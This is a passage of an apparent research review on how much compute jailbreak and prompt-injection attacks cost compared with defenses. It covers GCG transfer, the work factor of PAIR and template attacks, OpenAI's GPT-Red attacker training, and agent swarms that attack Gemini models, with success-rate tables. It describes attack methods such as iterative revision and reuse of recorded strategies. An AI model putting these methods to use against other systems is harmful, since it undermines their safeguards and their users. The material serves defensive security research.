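Publishing a prefix makes a universal attack more valuable, because every application that uses the prefix has the same weakness. The provider can train a replacement in another four GPU-hours, but every developer then has to install it. If breaking each new version takes less compute than training it, the attacker can keep breaking replacements for longer than the provider can keep training them.

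Attacks are less dependable when reused on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on Qwen3-8B. Preparing the strings took little compute, but only 15% of the attacks succeeded, and further optimization on the small model soon stopped helping.

### The cheapest attack sets the price

Classical security measures a system's strength by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks by counting the operations an attack performs before it succeeds on half of the requests. They compared GCG with the rewriting attack PAIR and with ready-made templates, such as role-play or encoding the request in another format.

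When they moved from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion version, GCG became 20 times as expensive, but the templates only 2.8 times. On the larger model, GCG needed about 18 times as much compute as the templates. If $C_k(D)$ is the cost of attack $k$ after a defender has invested $D$, a sensible attacker pays

$$\min_k C_k(D)$$

and making GCG ten times as expensive leaves this minimum where it was if the templates still work. Howe and colleagues' curves describe token-level attacks only, so they may overstate what a jailbreak would cost.

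Using more compute for defense can make a model more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with further safety training by reinforcement learning. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original to 75% on the SafeRL version, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained adversarial prompts in natural language but no strings like GCG's. More training also does not always improve defense. In another family, Tulu 3, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of additional training and on 90% after the last.

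These tests allowed at most ten attempts, and no attack was adapted to a defense. The results are therefore better evidence for how the three attacks compare than for how much compute a patient attacker would need.

### More attempts and stronger attackers

Attackers who use language models spend most of their compute on queries and on the attacking model's reasoning. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared independent attempts with letting the attacking model see the results and revise its attack. Both methods used the same number of queries against an OpenAI model. Each succeeded more often with more queries, but revision worked better, and its lead grew as queries increased.

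OpenAI then trained a specialized attacker, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for successful prompt injections, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing the user's task. This training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it described in July 2026 as its most robust model yet against prompt injection. GPT-Red still found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models.

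Most outsiders could not afford to train such an attacker, but they can rent a strong general model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, organized 16 agents into eight teams of two. The agents tested injections, posted notes for one another and looked at the best attempts so far. Each agent could query the target 20 times per case, for a total of 320 queries. In each of the 100 cases, the agents tried to make the target call a harmless but irrelevant tool, so a model could not resist simply by recognizing danger. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

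| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |

Roughly doubling the queries raised the attack success rate against Gemini 4 Argon from 13% to 34%. If each query had been equally and independently likely to succeed, the rate would have risen to only about 26%. The later queries were apparently better than the earlier ones, as expected from agents that learn from failures, though the gap between 26% and 34% amounts to about eight cases.

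A stronger attacking model made at least as much difference as more queries. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, replacing the attacker with Gemini 4 Argon raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 27% to 66% with the same 150 queries. SecPO's ASR of 8.8% after 800 attempts was measured with an older search method, so it doesn't show how SecPO would fare against such a swarm.

Attackers also gained from reusing successful strategies. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no strategies prepared in advance, 65% of attacks succeeded within 150 queries. The success rate was 95% when the agents could record each successful strategy and use it in later cases. This resembles a universal attack, except that the attacker reuses a strategy instead of a fixed string.

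Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' usual safeguards, so a deployed service might resist attacks for longer. They kept the number of agents at 16 throughout, so their results don't show how much a larger swarm would add. Because they counted queries instead of operations, nobody can yet plot their results on the same axes as Howe and colleagues' curves. Such a comparison would also have to settle whether to include the training of Gemini 4 Argon in the attacker's costs. Google paid for that training for other reasons, and anyone who rents the model pays only a small part of the cost.
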